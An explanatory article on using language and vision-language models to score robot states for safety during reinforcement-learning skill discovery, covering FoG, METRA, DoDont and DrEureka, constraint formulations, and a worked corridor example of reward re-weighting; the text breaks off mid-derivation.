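# Language-model guidance for safety constraints in learned robot skills

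## Background: robot skills learned without a task reward, and what a safety constraint is

In language-model guidance for robot skills, a large pretrained model evaluates the situations a robot gets into, and those evaluations change what the robot learns. Researchers developed this method for robots that practise in simulation without a task. These robots learn a wide range of movements, including some that would break a real machine or take it where it should not go. *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models* (Yang, Moerland and colleagues, 2025) presents the central example, Foundation model Guided skill discovery (FoG), which multiplies the robot's reward by a safety score from a pretrained model.

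### Learning without a task

Reinforcement learning is learning by trial and error. At each time step the robot is in a state s, which may be a list of numbers (joint angles, speeds, position) or a camera image. It takes an action a and arrives in a new state s′. The policy π, usually a neural network, gives the probability of each action in each state. A reward function R pays a number at every step, and training adjusts the policy so that the total rises. Later rewards usually count for less. In the standard form, as Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, give it, training maximises

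J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ],

where E is the average over everything that can happen while the robot follows π, and the discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. Whatever the designer cares about has to be in R, and each new task needs a new R.

Skill discovery trains a robot without a task reward. A single policy receives the state and an extra input z, the skill code. The training program draws z at random at the start of each episode, holds it fixed until the end, and rewards the robot when different codes lead to different places. After training, each code produces one behaviour, called a skill, and a separate controller can choose among the skills to perform a useful task. Interest in skill discovery has moved towards walking robots. *Diverse Skill Discovery for Quadruped Robots via Unsupervised Learning* (2026), for example, applies it to four-legged robots.

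Earlier methods paid for skills that an observer could tell apart. A robot can meet that standard by holding slightly different poses on the spot, and many did. Park, Rybkin and Levine (2023), in *METRA*, trace the weakness to the quantity these methods maximise, the mutual information between states and codes, which does not depend on how far apart two behaviours are. Their own method, METRA, builds distance into the reward. A second network φ maps each state to a point in a space with as many dimensions as z (two for some of their robots, four for another), and each step pays

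r = (φ(s′) − φ(s))·z.

The product is large when the step moves the robot's point in the direction of z. Without a limit on φ, training could inflate the product by stretching φ until even a twitch of one leg produced a large value. METRA therefore requires that φ change by at most 1 between any two states one step apart (‖φ(s) − φ(s′)‖ ≤ 1). The distance between any two states in φ's space is then at most their temporal distance, which is Park and colleagues' term for the number of steps on the quickest route between them.

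Over a whole episode the intermediate terms cancel, and the rewards sum to (φ(s_T) − φ(s₀))·z, the distance between the start and the end measured along z. If z has length 1 and the episode has 200 steps, the robot can earn at most 200, and only if every step moves it as far as possible along z. The codes cover all directions, so the trained skills fan out from the starting point. Because φ has few dimensions, training uses them to represent the aspects of the state that take longest to traverse. For a walking robot that is mostly its position on the floor, since crossing the floor takes far longer than rearranging the legs.

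Park and colleagues compared METRA with 11 earlier methods in five simulated environments. METRA was the only method that found locomotion skills for a simulated quadruped and a simulated humanoid from 64 × 64-pixel camera images alone. Guided methods such as FoG build on it for this reason.

METRA's reward has no term for posture, damage or forbidden areas. A cheetah robot that rolls across the floor gets the same reward as one that runs the same distance. Flipping over can itself earn reward, because an upside-down state is several steps away from an upright one. With discrete codes, METRA learned to do backflips, which Park and colleagues count among its more diverse behaviours. When Yang and colleagues trained METRA on a simulated cheetah from camera images, the cheetah flipped over in more than 70% of episodes. A robot that refused to go east because of a stairwell there would lose the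 reward for the codes that point east. By itself, METRA's reward discourages only hazards that stop the robot from travelling further, and a simulator that does not model damage contains few of these.

A skill can also achieve the right result in the wrong way. *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* (Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana, 2025) gives the example of a humanoid that delivers a glass of water by carrying it on its back.

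### The hazard region and what one can demand about it

The hazard region (H) is the set of states that the designer wants the robot never to enter. It can consist of places, such as a fenced-off part of a factory floor, postures, such as lying upside down, or both. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) calls this a set of unsafe states. Even once H is defined, "keep out of H" can mean a preference, a constraint or a guarantee.

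A preference reduces the reward for being in H. The simplest version subtracts a penalty for each step the robot spends there. Suppose the penalty is 5, and a route with three steps in H leads to 20 units of reward that the robot cannot get any other way. The route nets 5 units, so the best policy goes through H. A large enough penalty would change this, but the designer has to find out how large, and the figure may differ for every layout of the room.

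Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that a fixed penalty is usually the wrong tool for a requirement that must be met. A penalty sets how harm is weighed against performance, but not how much harm is acceptable. This leaves no stated limit to check the result against, and lowering the penalty looks like routine tuning. Finding a workable penalty is also slow, and took seven training runs in their example of a network that had to have half its parameters at zero. Sometimes no penalty works at all. Their toy problem is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ ε, where ε lies between 0 and 1. The solution is x = arcsin ε. If a penalty replaces the constraint, the problem becomes minimising cos x + c·sin x. Every c below 1 then gives x = π/2, where the violation is largest, and every c above 1 gives x = 0, which is far more cautious than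 the constraint requires. This problem doesn't involve a robot, and the jump need not occur in every robot task, but any penalty leaves the acceptable level of harm unstated. Ramirez and colleagues accept penalties for soft preferences.

A constraint states the level. The usual form is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. (A Markov decision process is the arrangement of states, actions and rewards described above.) A CMDP adds a cost c, which counts harm at each step, and a budget d:

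maximise J(π) subject to J_c(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ] ≤ d.

A policy that exceeds its budget is inadmissible, whatever reward it earns. If there are several kinds of harm, each has its own cost and budget. Achiam and colleagues used this form in 2017, and new algorithms such as *CSPO* (2026) still start from it. A common way to train under it is to penalize cost and adjust the penalty's weight during training. To express "keep out of H", the designer sets c to 1 inside H and 0 elsewhere. J_c is then the expected number of steps spent in H per episode, with later steps discounted.

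The budget limits an average, so policies with different risks can be equally acceptable under the CMDP. If d is 0.1 and costs are not discounted, a policy that spends one step in H every ten episodes just meets the budget, and so does one that spends ten steps there in a single episode out of 100. If a single step in H would destroy the robot, the first policy is ten times as likely as the second to destroy it in a given episode.

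What many designers have in mind is closer to a chance constraint, which caps the probability that the robot enters H at any point in the episode. Wachi and colleagues give the inequality that connects the two:

P(the robot enters H at least once) ≤ E[number of steps in H].

The inequality holds because every episode that enters H adds at least one step to the right-hand side. An undiscounted budget of 0.1 therefore limits the share of episodes that enter H to at most 10%. A discounted budget doesn't guarantee this. With γ = 0.99, a step in H at time 100 counts as only 0.37, so a policy that visits H for one step at that time can do so in about 27% of episodes and still have a discounted cost of 0.1.

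Under a guarantee, the robot must stay outside H at every step with probability 1. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) surveys methods for constraints that apply at every step, and names driving and robot manipulation as tasks that need them. A CMDP with a budget of zero is equivalent in theory, since an expected count of zero visits to H means the robot never enters it. But training estimates that expectation from a finite sample of episodes, and the true value may be above zero even if the robot never entered H in the sample.

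Strict safety guarantees are hard to obtain. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) calls strict satisfaction at every step impractical in a random environment, because the safety cost of a step is itself random and may have no upper bound. It aims to satisfy the constraints with high probability instead. According to *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025), hard safety needs an accurate model of the system and some tolerance for overcautious behaviour. The review considers hard safety appropriate where one violation would be catastrophic, and softer methods appropriate for exploration in simulation. It advises combining them by shaping the reward during training, then putting a hard filter on the robot's actions when it runs.

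The word "enforce" blurs these differences. Achiam and colleagues write of "enforcing constraints" when the constraints concern expected cost. *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls hard constraints "actively enforced" and says that soft ones "encourage" safe behaviour, but it also writes of enforcing constraints "with some probability". In *Safe Learning in Robotics*, Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) divide safety into three levels: satisfaction encouraged, satisfaction with a given probability, and satisfaction guaranteed. They put limits on expected total cost at the lowest level, together with penalties. That seems a little hard on the CMDP, which at least gives an inspector a number to check, but they are right that neither approach assures that this robot will stay out of H on this run. In ordinary speech, to enforce a rule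 is to make sure nobody breaks it, so a claim to enforce "never enter H" is a claim to a guarantee. Training under a CMDP can at most enforce a limit on expected total cost, and lowering the reward in H does not enforce even that, however seldom the trained robot goes there.

### Why ask a language model

All three demands assume that someone can tell the training program which states belong to H. For a place, this often means comparing coordinates, but postures are harder to define. A humanoid in Yang and colleagues' experiments has 21 controls, and they know of no easy formula for when its body is "twisted" and when it is "stretched", though people recognise the difference at a glance. Even for flipping, a hand-written reward did badly when they tried one that rewarded the cheetah for running and penalised it for flipping. For forbidden areas, however, a hand-written rule gave the best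 results of any method they compared. The case for asking a model is therefore much stronger for postures than for places.

Other sources of judgement require human effort. *Do's and Don'ts* (2024) trains a classifier on videos of wanted and unwanted behaviour, which someone must supply. Hussonnois and colleagues have a person compare pairs of the robot's movements during training. They object to safety rules written in advance because such rules cover only what the user already knows, while the robot may discover dangers the user never thought of. A pretrained model is attractive because it already has broad knowledge and can judge millions of states without human effort.

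These models, often called foundation models, include language models and vision-language models. A language model takes in text and produces text, including program code, so a designer can describe a robot's state variables and ask for a function that detects a flip. Vision-language models also handle images. Some answer in words, so a designer can show one a picture and ask whether the scene is dangerous.

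CLIP, the vision-language model FoG uses for camera images, outputs embeddings rather than words. An embedding is a list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million images from the internet with their accompanying texts. Its two encoders, one for images and one for text, produce embeddings in the same space. The cosine of the angle between two embeddings measures their similarity, and is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Each training update used a batch of 32,768 image-text pairs, raising the cosine between every image and its own text and lowering it for the roughly one billion wrong pairings in the batch.

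CLIP can compare a camera frame with a sentence by embedding both and taking the cosine between the embeddings. To sort frames into two classes, we write a sentence for each class, such as "The simulated two-leg robot flips over" and "The simulated two-leg robot stands normally", and choose the one with the higher cosine with the frame. Only the comparison is informative, because captions about the same scene tend to have similar embeddings. *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) reports an average cosine of 0.883 between captions describing a safe racecar and captions describing one in danger, exactly the same as the average among the safe captions. CLIP was trained to match text with pictures, without any labels for danger.

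Models that answer in words recognise many hazards. *Look Before You Jump In* (2026) tested twelve of them on 91 hazardous household scenes, such as a microwave door about to close on a cat. Asked directly, ten of the twelve judged more than 87% of the hazardous instructions risky. When the same models controlled the robot, only two refused in more than 70% of episodes. That gap is an argument for using such a model as a judge during training and having a separate policy control the robot. The results are weaker support for using CLIP as the judge, because CLIP cannot answer questions. They also concern household accidents, whereas the judge in a skill-discovery run has to decide whether a simulated cheetah is the right way up in a 64 × 64 pixel image.

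## Turning a described hazard into a score on states

Skill discovery takes a robot through more states than anyone could judge by hand. The example settings that Park and colleagues published with METRA's code collect eight 200-step episodes in each round of training on a simulated cheetah. Yang and colleagues trained their state-based cheetah for 9,000 rounds, which at that rate comes to 14.4 million steps. The designer therefore needs a score function f(s), a rule that a computer can apply to every state. FoG's usual rule gives 1 for a desirable state and α for an undesirable one. Yang and colleagues set α to 0 in most of their experiments.

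Researchers have scored states for a described hazard by having a language model write the scoring rule as code, using an image-text model to compare camera frames with sentences, or training a classifier on labelled video. A language model can also write the entire reward, including its safety terms.

### A test written in code

When the state is a list of numbers, the rule can be a short program. Yang and colleagues gave ChatGPT or Claude a description of the task, the states and the actions, and asked for a Python function to "check if the cheetah is flipped over or not". The function they got back takes the angle of the cheetah's front tip, in radians, and computes

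flipped(s) = 1 if |angle| > π/2, otherwise 0.

Since π/2 radians is 90 degrees, the test detects a cheetah that has tipped past vertical, and the absolute value covers both directions. For Ant, a simulated robot with four legs, the prompt mentioned that the robot always starts at the origin and asked whether it was in the northern part of the plane. The answer was

north(s) = 1 if y > 0, otherwise 0.

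The language model found the relevant number in the state and set a threshold. The researchers had already decided that the cheetah should not flip and that the Ant should stay out of the south, and they did not ask the model in either prompt what was dangerous. Once the function exists, training no longer uses the language model, and the test runs on every state with almost no computation.

The two functions give an output of 1 opposite meanings. For the Ant it means "desirable", so north(s) can serve directly as a score with α = 0. For the cheetah it means "undesirable", so the score has to be 1 − flipped(s). Yang and colleagues do not show that step, but without it the score would reward the cheetah only for time spent upside down.

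That mistake would be obvious from watching the robot, but others are harder to notice because a faulty test can run without any error message. Both functions read a number from a fixed position in a list, and the right position depends on the simulator's settings. The Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah*, a documentation page for a standard version of this robot, describes two layouts. By default, the state is a list of 17 numbers, starting with the height of the front tip and then its angle. Python counts from 0, so the angle is at position 1. An option adds the robot's x-coordinate to the front of the list, which shifts everything else by one and puts the height at position 1.

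A flip test written for the 17-number layout would still run on the 18-number one, but it would compare a height in metres with 1.57. A cheetah lying on its back is well below that height, so the test would return "not flipped" at every step. Every state would score 1, and the robot would train as if it had no guidance.

Documentation can also mislead the person or language model writing the test. Gym Library's *Half Cheetah*, an older page for the same robot, also gives the state 17 numbers, but it lists the x-coordinate first and the angle of the front tip at position 2. In the Farama Foundation's default layout, position 2 is the angle of the back thigh, so a test of the front tip based on the older page would monitor the back thigh instead. The Ant's default observation leaves out the x- and y-coordinates of the torso, according to the Farama Foundation, so a test for "north" works only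 if the designer has included them. The generated Ant function has a comment that begins "Assuming the second element", an assumption that needs checking.

Even a test that uses the right number can be wrong after a somersault. The Farama Foundation gives the angle's range as minus infinity to infinity, so the angle can keep rising past a full turn. A cheetah that has turned over once and landed on its feet is at about 6.28 radians, and the test marks it as flipped until it rolls back the other way. This may suit a designer who wants no rolling at all, but a test for the posture itself should check whether the cosine of the angle is negative, since the cosine depends only on which way up the body is.

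A few minutes of testing would catch all of these errors. The designer puts the simulated robot upright, on its back, and upright again after a full turn, and compares the function's output with what is on the screen. Reading the code is not enough, because code with the wrong index looks as sensible as code with the right one.

### Two sentences and a camera frame

A camera image has no entry for "angle of the front tip". For robots that learn from images, Yang and colleagues turn CLIP's comparison between a frame and two sentences into a score. With t₁ as the sentence for the desirable condition and t₂ as the one for the undesirable condition, the score is

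f(s) = 1 if cos(E_s, E_t₁) > cos(E_s, E_t₂), otherwise α,

where E_s is the embedding of the frame and E_t₁ and E_t₂ are the embeddings of the sentences. Suppose a frame of the cheetah has a cosine of 0.24 with the sentence about standing normally and 0.23 with the one about flipping over. It scores 1. So does a frame with cosines of 0.30 and 0.15, although the second comparison is far more decisive.

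It may seem wasteful to discard the size of the gap. Yang and colleagues also tried a graded score that keeps it:

f(s) = e^c₁ / (e^c₁ + e^c₂),

where c₁ and c₂ are the two cosines. For the frames above, this formula gives 0.502 and 0.537. The scores barely differ because cosines are small numbers and the gaps between them are smaller still. Multiplying the skill reward by such a score roughly halves it everywhere, whatever the robot is doing, and the graded version did poorly in their tests. Multiplying the cosines by 100 before taking exponentials would spread the same two frames out to 0.73 and almost exactly 1, but the formula has no such factor. The designer would also have to choose the factor, whereas the two-valued rule needs only α.

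The rule favors states that match whichever sentence is labeled desirable, whether or not that sentence describes something harmful. To get a humanoid robot into twisted postures, Yang and colleagues contrasted "The simulated humanoid robot is twisted" with the same sentence ending in "stretched", and labeled the "twisted" sentence desirable. Swapping the labels would have reversed the preference without changing the cosine similarities CLIP computed.

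In the experiments on hazardous areas, Yang and colleagues declared the right-hand side of the track hazardous for the cheetah and the bottom-left area of the plane hazardous for a four-legged robot. Nothing in the images looks dangerous there, but the floor has a colour gradient, a standard device in image-based skill discovery that lets the robot locate itself by camera. The sentences describing the hazardous and safe areas therefore name colours. For the cheetah, they are "The underneath plane is Yellow-Orange" for the hazardous side and "The underneath plane is Green-Blue" for the safe side. The four-legged robot's pair contrasts Pink-Purple with Green-Blue.

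A person decided which area was dangerous and then identified its colour, so CLIP only had to tell orange from blue, which a few lines of code could do by averaging the pixels. The experiment tests whether a sentence about something visible can steer a robot away from a region, but not whether CLIP would pick out an open stairwell or a running machine as a place to avoid. These sentences would be useless in a building with a plain grey floor.

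Describing a place by colour also means the designer can't set its border directly. The Ant's code puts the border at y = 0. On a floor that shades gradually from blue to orange, the border falls wherever the two cosines are equal, and the designer can find it only by scoring frames from many positions. If the hazard is a drop, the designer would want to know where the border is to within a few centimetres.

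One score can combine several conditions. In Yang and colleagues' version, each condition has its own pair of sentences, and a frame scores 1 only if the desirable sentence matches it better than the undesirable one in every pair. With two conditions and α = 0, a robot that stays upright in the forbidden area gets the same low score as one that lies on its back there. In a preliminary trial, the cheetah robot learned to satisfy one of the two conditions and ignored the other.

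Scoring images takes more computation than running a line of code, because CLIP has to process each frame. Yang and colleagues reduce the work by scoring every Nth frame and reusing the result for the N − 1 frames that follow. They used N = 2 unless they were testing other values. Their image-based cheetah trained for 2,000 rounds, so at eight 200-step episodes per round, CLIP would have embedded about 1.6 million images. Training took about 1.5 times as long as METRA alone, and no run lasted more than 24 hours on A100 and H100 processors. A larger N reduces the computation further, but a robot could then tip over and recover between two scored frames without affecting its score.

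Asking a chat model about every state would take far more computation. An earlier method, language-guided skill discovery, uses a language model to describe each state in text and measures how different the descriptions are. Yang and colleagues object that querying a model at every step takes a lot of computation, and that a text-only model can't process images.

### Labelled video

Some behaviour is easier to show than to describe. DoDont, the method introduced in *Do's and Don'ts*, uses videos instead of sentences, usually four of behaviour the designer wants and four of behaviour to avoid. Each video needs only a label marking it as wanted or unwanted, not a record of the robot's actions or a reward for each frame.

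The training program cuts every video into pairs of neighbouring frames (s, s′). A pair gets the label y = 1 if it comes from a "do" video and y = 0 if it comes from a "don't" video. A neural network then learns to output a number p between 0 and 1 for each pair, by minimising the average of

−y log p(s, s′) − (1 − y) log(1 − p(s, s′)).

For a pair from a "do" video, only the first term of the loss counts. An output of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11 and an output of 0.1 gives 2.30, so confident mistakes produce a much larger loss. After this stage the network stays fixed, and its output serves as the score while the robot learns skills. Unlike FoG's usual rule, the network gives intermediate values.

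Because the network takes two frames, it can respond to movement. A single picture of a cheetah on its hind legs may look the same whether the robot is rearing up or coming down, but two successive pictures show which. FoG scores one state at a time, which Yang and colleagues list as a limitation because the score may miss faults in how a movement unfolds. They suggest scoring sequences of states. A pair is the shortest sequence, and it is too short for a rule such as "stop before you cross the yellow line".

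The labels are coarse. If a robot walks normally for three seconds and then trips, every pair in that video gets a 0, even those from the normal walking. The network has to learn from a handful of videos which difference matters, and it may learn the wrong one. This happened when Yang and colleagues trained a DoDont classifier on images of the cheetah on a coloured floor. They stopped training once the classifier was more than 97% accurate, but it had learned to use the colour of the floor instead of the robot's posture, and it gave high scores to flipped cheetahs unlike those in its videos. The accuracy figure did not reveal this because colour and posture happened to go together in the footage.

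The original DoDont experiments avoided the problem by using a plain floor. But METRA cannot learn from images to travel in different directions if the floor looks the same everywhere, so DoDont gave images to the classifier and numerical states to the part that learns skills. That works in a simulator, where both are available. A robot with only a camera would need the coloured floor or some other landmark, and the classifier could exploit it.

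*Do's and Don'ts* argues that videos are easy to collect. This is true for bad behaviour, since the "don't" videos in its running experiments show robots taking random actions. Good behaviour is harder to film because it requires a robot that already behaves well. For their DoDont comparison, Yang and colleagues used videos of robots they had trained with FoG. They found demonstrations hard to obtain for the humanoid and left DoDont out of the humanoid experiment.

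Using CLIP to sort the frames can save labour. In DoDont+, a variant by Yang and colleagues, CLIP moves frames between the two sets of videos before the classifier trains on them. The resulting classifier was about 70% accurate. Because its training data included frames that CLIP had sorted wrongly, it repeated CLIP's mistakes throughout the robot's training.

### Writing the whole reward

A language model can also write a complete reward function, in which safety is one part of the formula. Eureka does this for a single task in a simulator. *DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) describes Eureka's procedure and extends it to real robots. The language model, GPT-4 in the paper's experiments, receives a description of the task and the simulator's code, and writes several candidate reward functions. Eureka trains a policy with each candidate and scores the policy on the task. It then returns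 the best candidate to the language model, with its score and training statistics, and asks for a better one. After several rounds, Eureka outputs the best reward function found and the policy trained with it.

This search is biased against safety because a simulated robot can often go faster by overloading its motors or moving in ways a real machine could not sustain, and a reward that penalises such behaviour tends to produce a lower score. Ma and colleagues considered adding safety terms to the finished reward by hand, but objected that someone would have to define each term and that giving a term too much weight could make the robot too cautious to do anything useful. Instead, they put the safety requirements in the prompt so that the language model would balance them against the task as it wrote the reward.

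Their main example is the Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot with 12 joints. In the basic prompt, they ask for a reward that makes it run forward at exactly 2 metres per second. In the version with the safety instruction, they add that the policy will run on a real robot and should be steady, with little change from one action to the next. The torso should also stay level at a height of about 0.34 metres, and the legs should move smoothly and stay within their joint limits.

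Without the instruction, Eureka ended up with

R = exp(−(v − 2)²/2) − 0.25·|Δa| − 0.25·‖ω‖,

where v is the forward speed, Δa is the change in action since the last step, and ω is the body's angular velocity. The formula discourages jerking and spinning. It does not mention height or joint limits, so a robot that drags its hip along the ground loses nothing for it directly. With the instruction, the result was

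R = exp(−|v − 2|) · exp(−5·|h − 0.34|) · exp(−5·tilt) · L · exp(−0.1·|Δa|).

Here h is the height of the torso, tilt measures how far the body is from level, and L is 0 if any joint is outside its limits and 1 otherwise. The reward now multiplies its terms instead of adding them. A torso 10 centimetres too low multiplies the reward by 0.61, and a joint outside its limits reduces it to zero at any speed. L has the same effect as a FoG score with α = 0. GPT-4 produced this form without being asked for a score function.

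Ma and colleagues trained policies with each of the two rewards and tested them on the real robot along a five-metre track. For this comparison they left out DrEureka's other main component, domain randomisation, which varies friction, mass and other physical quantities during training so that the policy can handle differences between the simulator and the real world.

| Prompt | Speed in simulation (m/s) | Speed on the real robot (m/s) |
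|---|---|---|
| With the safety instruction | 1.70 ± 0.11 | 1.21 ± 0.39 |
| Without it | 1.83 ± 0.05 | 0.0 ± 0.0 |

The policy trained without the instruction was slightly faster in simulation, but the simulated robot dragged three of its feet and its hip along the ground. The real robot fell face-first at the starting line when it ran this policy. It walked when it ran the policy trained with the instruction, and adding domain randomisation raised the average speed to 1.66 metres per second.

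That is a large effect for a few sentences in a prompt, and it appeared on hardware, where most work on guided skills has not been tested. But writing those sentences required engineering knowledge, such as the Go1's proper torso height of 0.34 metres and the need to respect its joint limits. The experiment does not show what GPT-4 would have written if the prompt had asked only for safe running. The table also reports speed, with a fall counted as zero metres per second, so it would not show motor strain or near misses.

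The instruction changes which candidates GPT-4 writes, but the search still selects among them without regard to safety. Eureka's measure of success for this task is exp(−(v − 2)²/0.25), summed over the episode, which depends only on speed. If GPT-4 had written one candidate that followed the instruction and another that followed it only superficially, and the second had matched the target speed more closely in simulation, Eureka would have kept the second.

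The same thing happened in a harder task, in which the Go1 balances on a yoga ball. GPT-4's first reward gave smooth movement a weight of 0.1. GPT-4 raised the weight to 0.5 after receiving the training results, and the final version used 1.0, with a further penalty of 0.3 on large actions. It based each revision on figures for how long the robot had stayed on the ball and how much each term had contributed to its reward. Nobody had specified how much jerking the motors could withstand. The weights are penalties of the kind Ramirez and colleagues criticise, tuned by a language model.

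### What each route needs, and what a person can check

| Route | What the designer supplies | Cost of judging | What a person can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code test (FoG) | A list of state variables and the hazard in words | One query to a language model, then almost nothing per state | The rule itself |
| Two sentences (FoG with CLIP) | Images that show the hazard, and a pair of sentences | One image embedding every N steps | The sentences, and scores on sample frames |
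| Video classifier (DoDont) | About eight sorted videos | Training the classifier, then one pass through it per step | The videos, and scores on sample frames |
| Whole reward (Eureka, DrEureka) | The simulator's code, a task with a measure of success, and safety requirements in words | A full training run for every candidate | The formula, though its effect shows only after training |

Code is by far the best choice for a forbidden place with known coordinates. It puts the boundary exactly where the designer wants it, and the code is easy to read. A language model is more useful when the state has dozens of unlabelled numbers and the designer would otherwise have to look up which one is the angle of the body. However, the designer still has to look it up to check the model's answer.

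Images suit hazards that are easy to see but hard to express in joint angles, such as a twisted posture. They do not help with hazards a camera cannot show. A frame of the Go1 running looks much the same whether its motors are well within their limits or close to burning out, whereas a reward function in code can include torque directly. Video has an advantage when a person can recognise bad behaviour but cannot describe it, provided that the good and bad videos do not also differ in some irrelevant way.

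A designer can check a CLIP score or a video classifier before training by running it on recorded episodes with a known outcome. Yang and colleagues did this with CLIP. In one episode, the cheetah flipped over around step 50 and the scores stayed low from then on, though scores across their recordings were noisy from frame to frame. The same check would have revealed the flaw in the classifier that relied on floor colour, if the recordings had included a flipped cheetah on a part of the floor where no "don't" video showed one.

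Whichever route the designer takes, a person has to name the hazard first, so Hussonnois and colleagues' objection to safety rules written in advance still applies. In these experiments, the yoga-ball prompt came closest to leaving the hazard open. It asked GPT-4 for terms that penalise "unsafe or infeasible" actions in general, but its next sentence mentioned jittery or fast actions that might burn out the motors. The only hazards GPT-4's final reward penalised were abrupt changes in action and large actions.

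## Multiplying the skill reward by the safety score

FoG makes one change to METRA's skill reward. When a step takes the robot from state s to state s′, the robot earns

r = f(s′) · (φ(s′) − φ(s))·z

instead of (φ(s′) − φ(s))·z alone. Here f(s′) is the score of the new state, usually 1 or α. Yang and colleagues score the state the robot reaches, not the one it leaves, because the destination is what they care about. DoDont had already multiplied METRA's reward by the output of its video classifier, and *Do's and Don'ts* points out that this takes a single extra line of code.

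The rule gives more reward for progress through desirable states than for progress through undesirable ones. But it does not penalize entering the hazard region, and in some layouts a robot can get more reward by entering it repeatedly.

### One training step

Suppose the skill code is z = (0.8, 0.6), and a step moves the robot's point in φ's space from (2.0, 1.0) to (2.6, 1.3). The difference is (0.6, 0.3), and its length of 0.67 is within METRA's limit of 1. The skill reward is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.66. If the robot ends the step upright, it earns the full 0.66. If it ends upside down, it earns 0 with α = 0, or 0.33 with α = 0.5.

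The training program collects such steps by running several episodes and storing every step in a buffer. It then draws a batch of stored steps and makes three updates, which Park and colleagues set out for METRA:

1. It adjusts φ so that φ(s′) − φ(s) points further in the direction of z, with a charge for steps that exceed the limit of 1.
2. It raises that charge if φ has been breaking the limit, and lowers it if φ has stayed well inside.
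3. It trains the policy on the reward r.

DoDont's algorithm uses the score only in the third update, so φ learns as it does in METRA. Yang and colleagues also introduce the weight as a change to the policy's reward, but the objective in their appendix applies it to φ's training too.

The third update uses soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that trains an extra network to predict the total reward that will follow an action. The policy shifts towards actions with high predicted totals. This matters for safety because the policy can learn to take a step that earns no reward if it leads to steps that earn more.

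With α = 1, all states have the same weight and FoG is identical to METRA. With α = 0, a step into an undesirable state earns no reward. Yang and colleagues describe this setting as an attempt to avoid learning undesirable behaviour at all. Values in between discount the reward for such a step. In their experiments, the cheetah robot flipped more often as α rose, but α = 0 kept another robot close to its starting point.

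The weight shrinks losses as well as gains. A robot that moves against z normally receives a negative skill reward, but if the step ends in an undesirable state and α is 0, that loss disappears. A negative weight would be worse because it would turn a backward step inside the hazard region into a gain. *Do's and Don'ts* rescales its hand-written weights to keep them above zero, but it does so because it treats them as distances.

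### A hazard halfway along a corridor

An invented corridor illustrates the consequences, with totals that are calculated rather than measured in an experiment. The corridor's positions run from 0 to 12, and positions 6, 7 and 8 are the hazard region. The robot starts at 0 and has 20 steps, and in each it can move one position either way or stand still. φ is the position, α is 0, and z is +1, so progress towards 12 earns reward.

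A robot that walks to 5 and stops there earns 5. A robot that walks to 12 earns 9: 5 for the first five steps, nothing for the steps to 6, 7 and 8 in the hazard region, and 4 for the steps to 9, 10, 11 and 12. The three steps without reward do not deter it, because it would also have earned nothing by standing at 5. Discounting does not change which total is higher, because crossing adds later rewards and takes none away.

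The robot can earn even more by stepping back and forth between 8 and 9. It has earned 6 by the time it first reaches 9. Stepping back to 8 loses no reward because position 8 has a safety score of 0, and stepping forward to 9 again earns 1. Four of these loops take eight steps and earn 4. The last three steps take it to 12 and earn 3 more, for a total of 13. The reward rises with exposure to the hazard, since this robot spent seven steps in the hazard region, compared with three for the one that walked straight through and none for the one that stopped.

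Under METRA's reward alone, the loops would earn no net reward, because each backward step cancels a forward one. Multiplying by the safety score removes the penalty for the backward step but keeps the gain from the forward step. The table compares this multiplication with other ways of using the same hazard.

| Reward | Stop at 5 | Walk to 12 | Walk to 12 with four loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps in the hazard region | 0 | 3 | 7 |
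| METRA, no guidance | 5 | 12 | 12 |
| Re-weighting, α = 0 | 5 | 9 | 13 |
| Re-weighting, α = 0.5 | 5 | 10.5 | 12.5 |
| Score as a limit on distance | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| Penalty of 3 per hazard step | 5 | 3 | −9 |

No permitted value of α, from 0 to 1, fixes this. Walking through earns 9 + 3α and looping earns 13 − α, and both are always more than stopping earns. Raising α reduces the reward for looping but increases the reward for walking through.

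With a subtracted penalty of λ per hazard step, stopping still earns 5, walking through earns 12 − 3λ, and looping earns 12 − 7λ. Stopping is best once λ exceeds 7/3, whereas no value of α makes stopping best. The threshold for λ depends on the corridor. If the safe floor beyond the hazard were ten positions longer, and the robot had time to reach the end, λ would have to exceed 17/3. Ramirez and colleagues describe this problem with fixed penalties, and it is one reason to let training adjust the penalty.

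Re-weighting does help when there is a safe way around the hazard. Suppose a second lane runs alongside the first, and the hazard blocks only the first. A robot that changes lanes and walks to 12 earns the full 12, three more than one that walks straight through. This safe route would be the best one if the robot had no steps to spare. But with 20 steps, the robot can earn 15 by taking the safe lane to 9, moving back into the first lane, making three loops at the hazard's far edge and then walking to 12.

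Postures are an easier case, since a robot can often make the same progress in a different posture. Suppose a rolling cheetah moves forward at a steady pace and is upside down for 40% of its steps. With α = 0, it keeps 60% of its skill reward, so it would have to roll 1.67 times as fast as an upright run to get the same reward. If the robot can learn to run at close to its rolling speed, running gets more reward. This is still a preference in the background section's sense, because a robot that rolled fast enough would keep rolling.

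### Is the weight a distance?

Yang and colleagues claim that re-weighting is equivalent to something with a better pedigree. METRA belongs to a family of methods that limit how far φ may change between two states by a distance between those states. According to Yang and colleagues, multiplying the reward by the score is equivalent to leaving the reward alone and replacing METRA's limit of 1 with the score:

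‖φ(s) − φ(s′)‖ ≤ f(s′) for all neighbouring states s and s′.

A step into an undesirable state would then have almost no length in φ's space, so the robot could not earn much by taking it. If the two forms were equivalent, the loops in the corridor would earn nothing, because the reward in the distance form is still a difference between φ at two states, and those differences add up to zero over any loop.

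Their derivation defines a scaled function φ̃(s) = φ(s)f(s) and substitutes it into the re-weighted objective. Writing out the difference over one step gives

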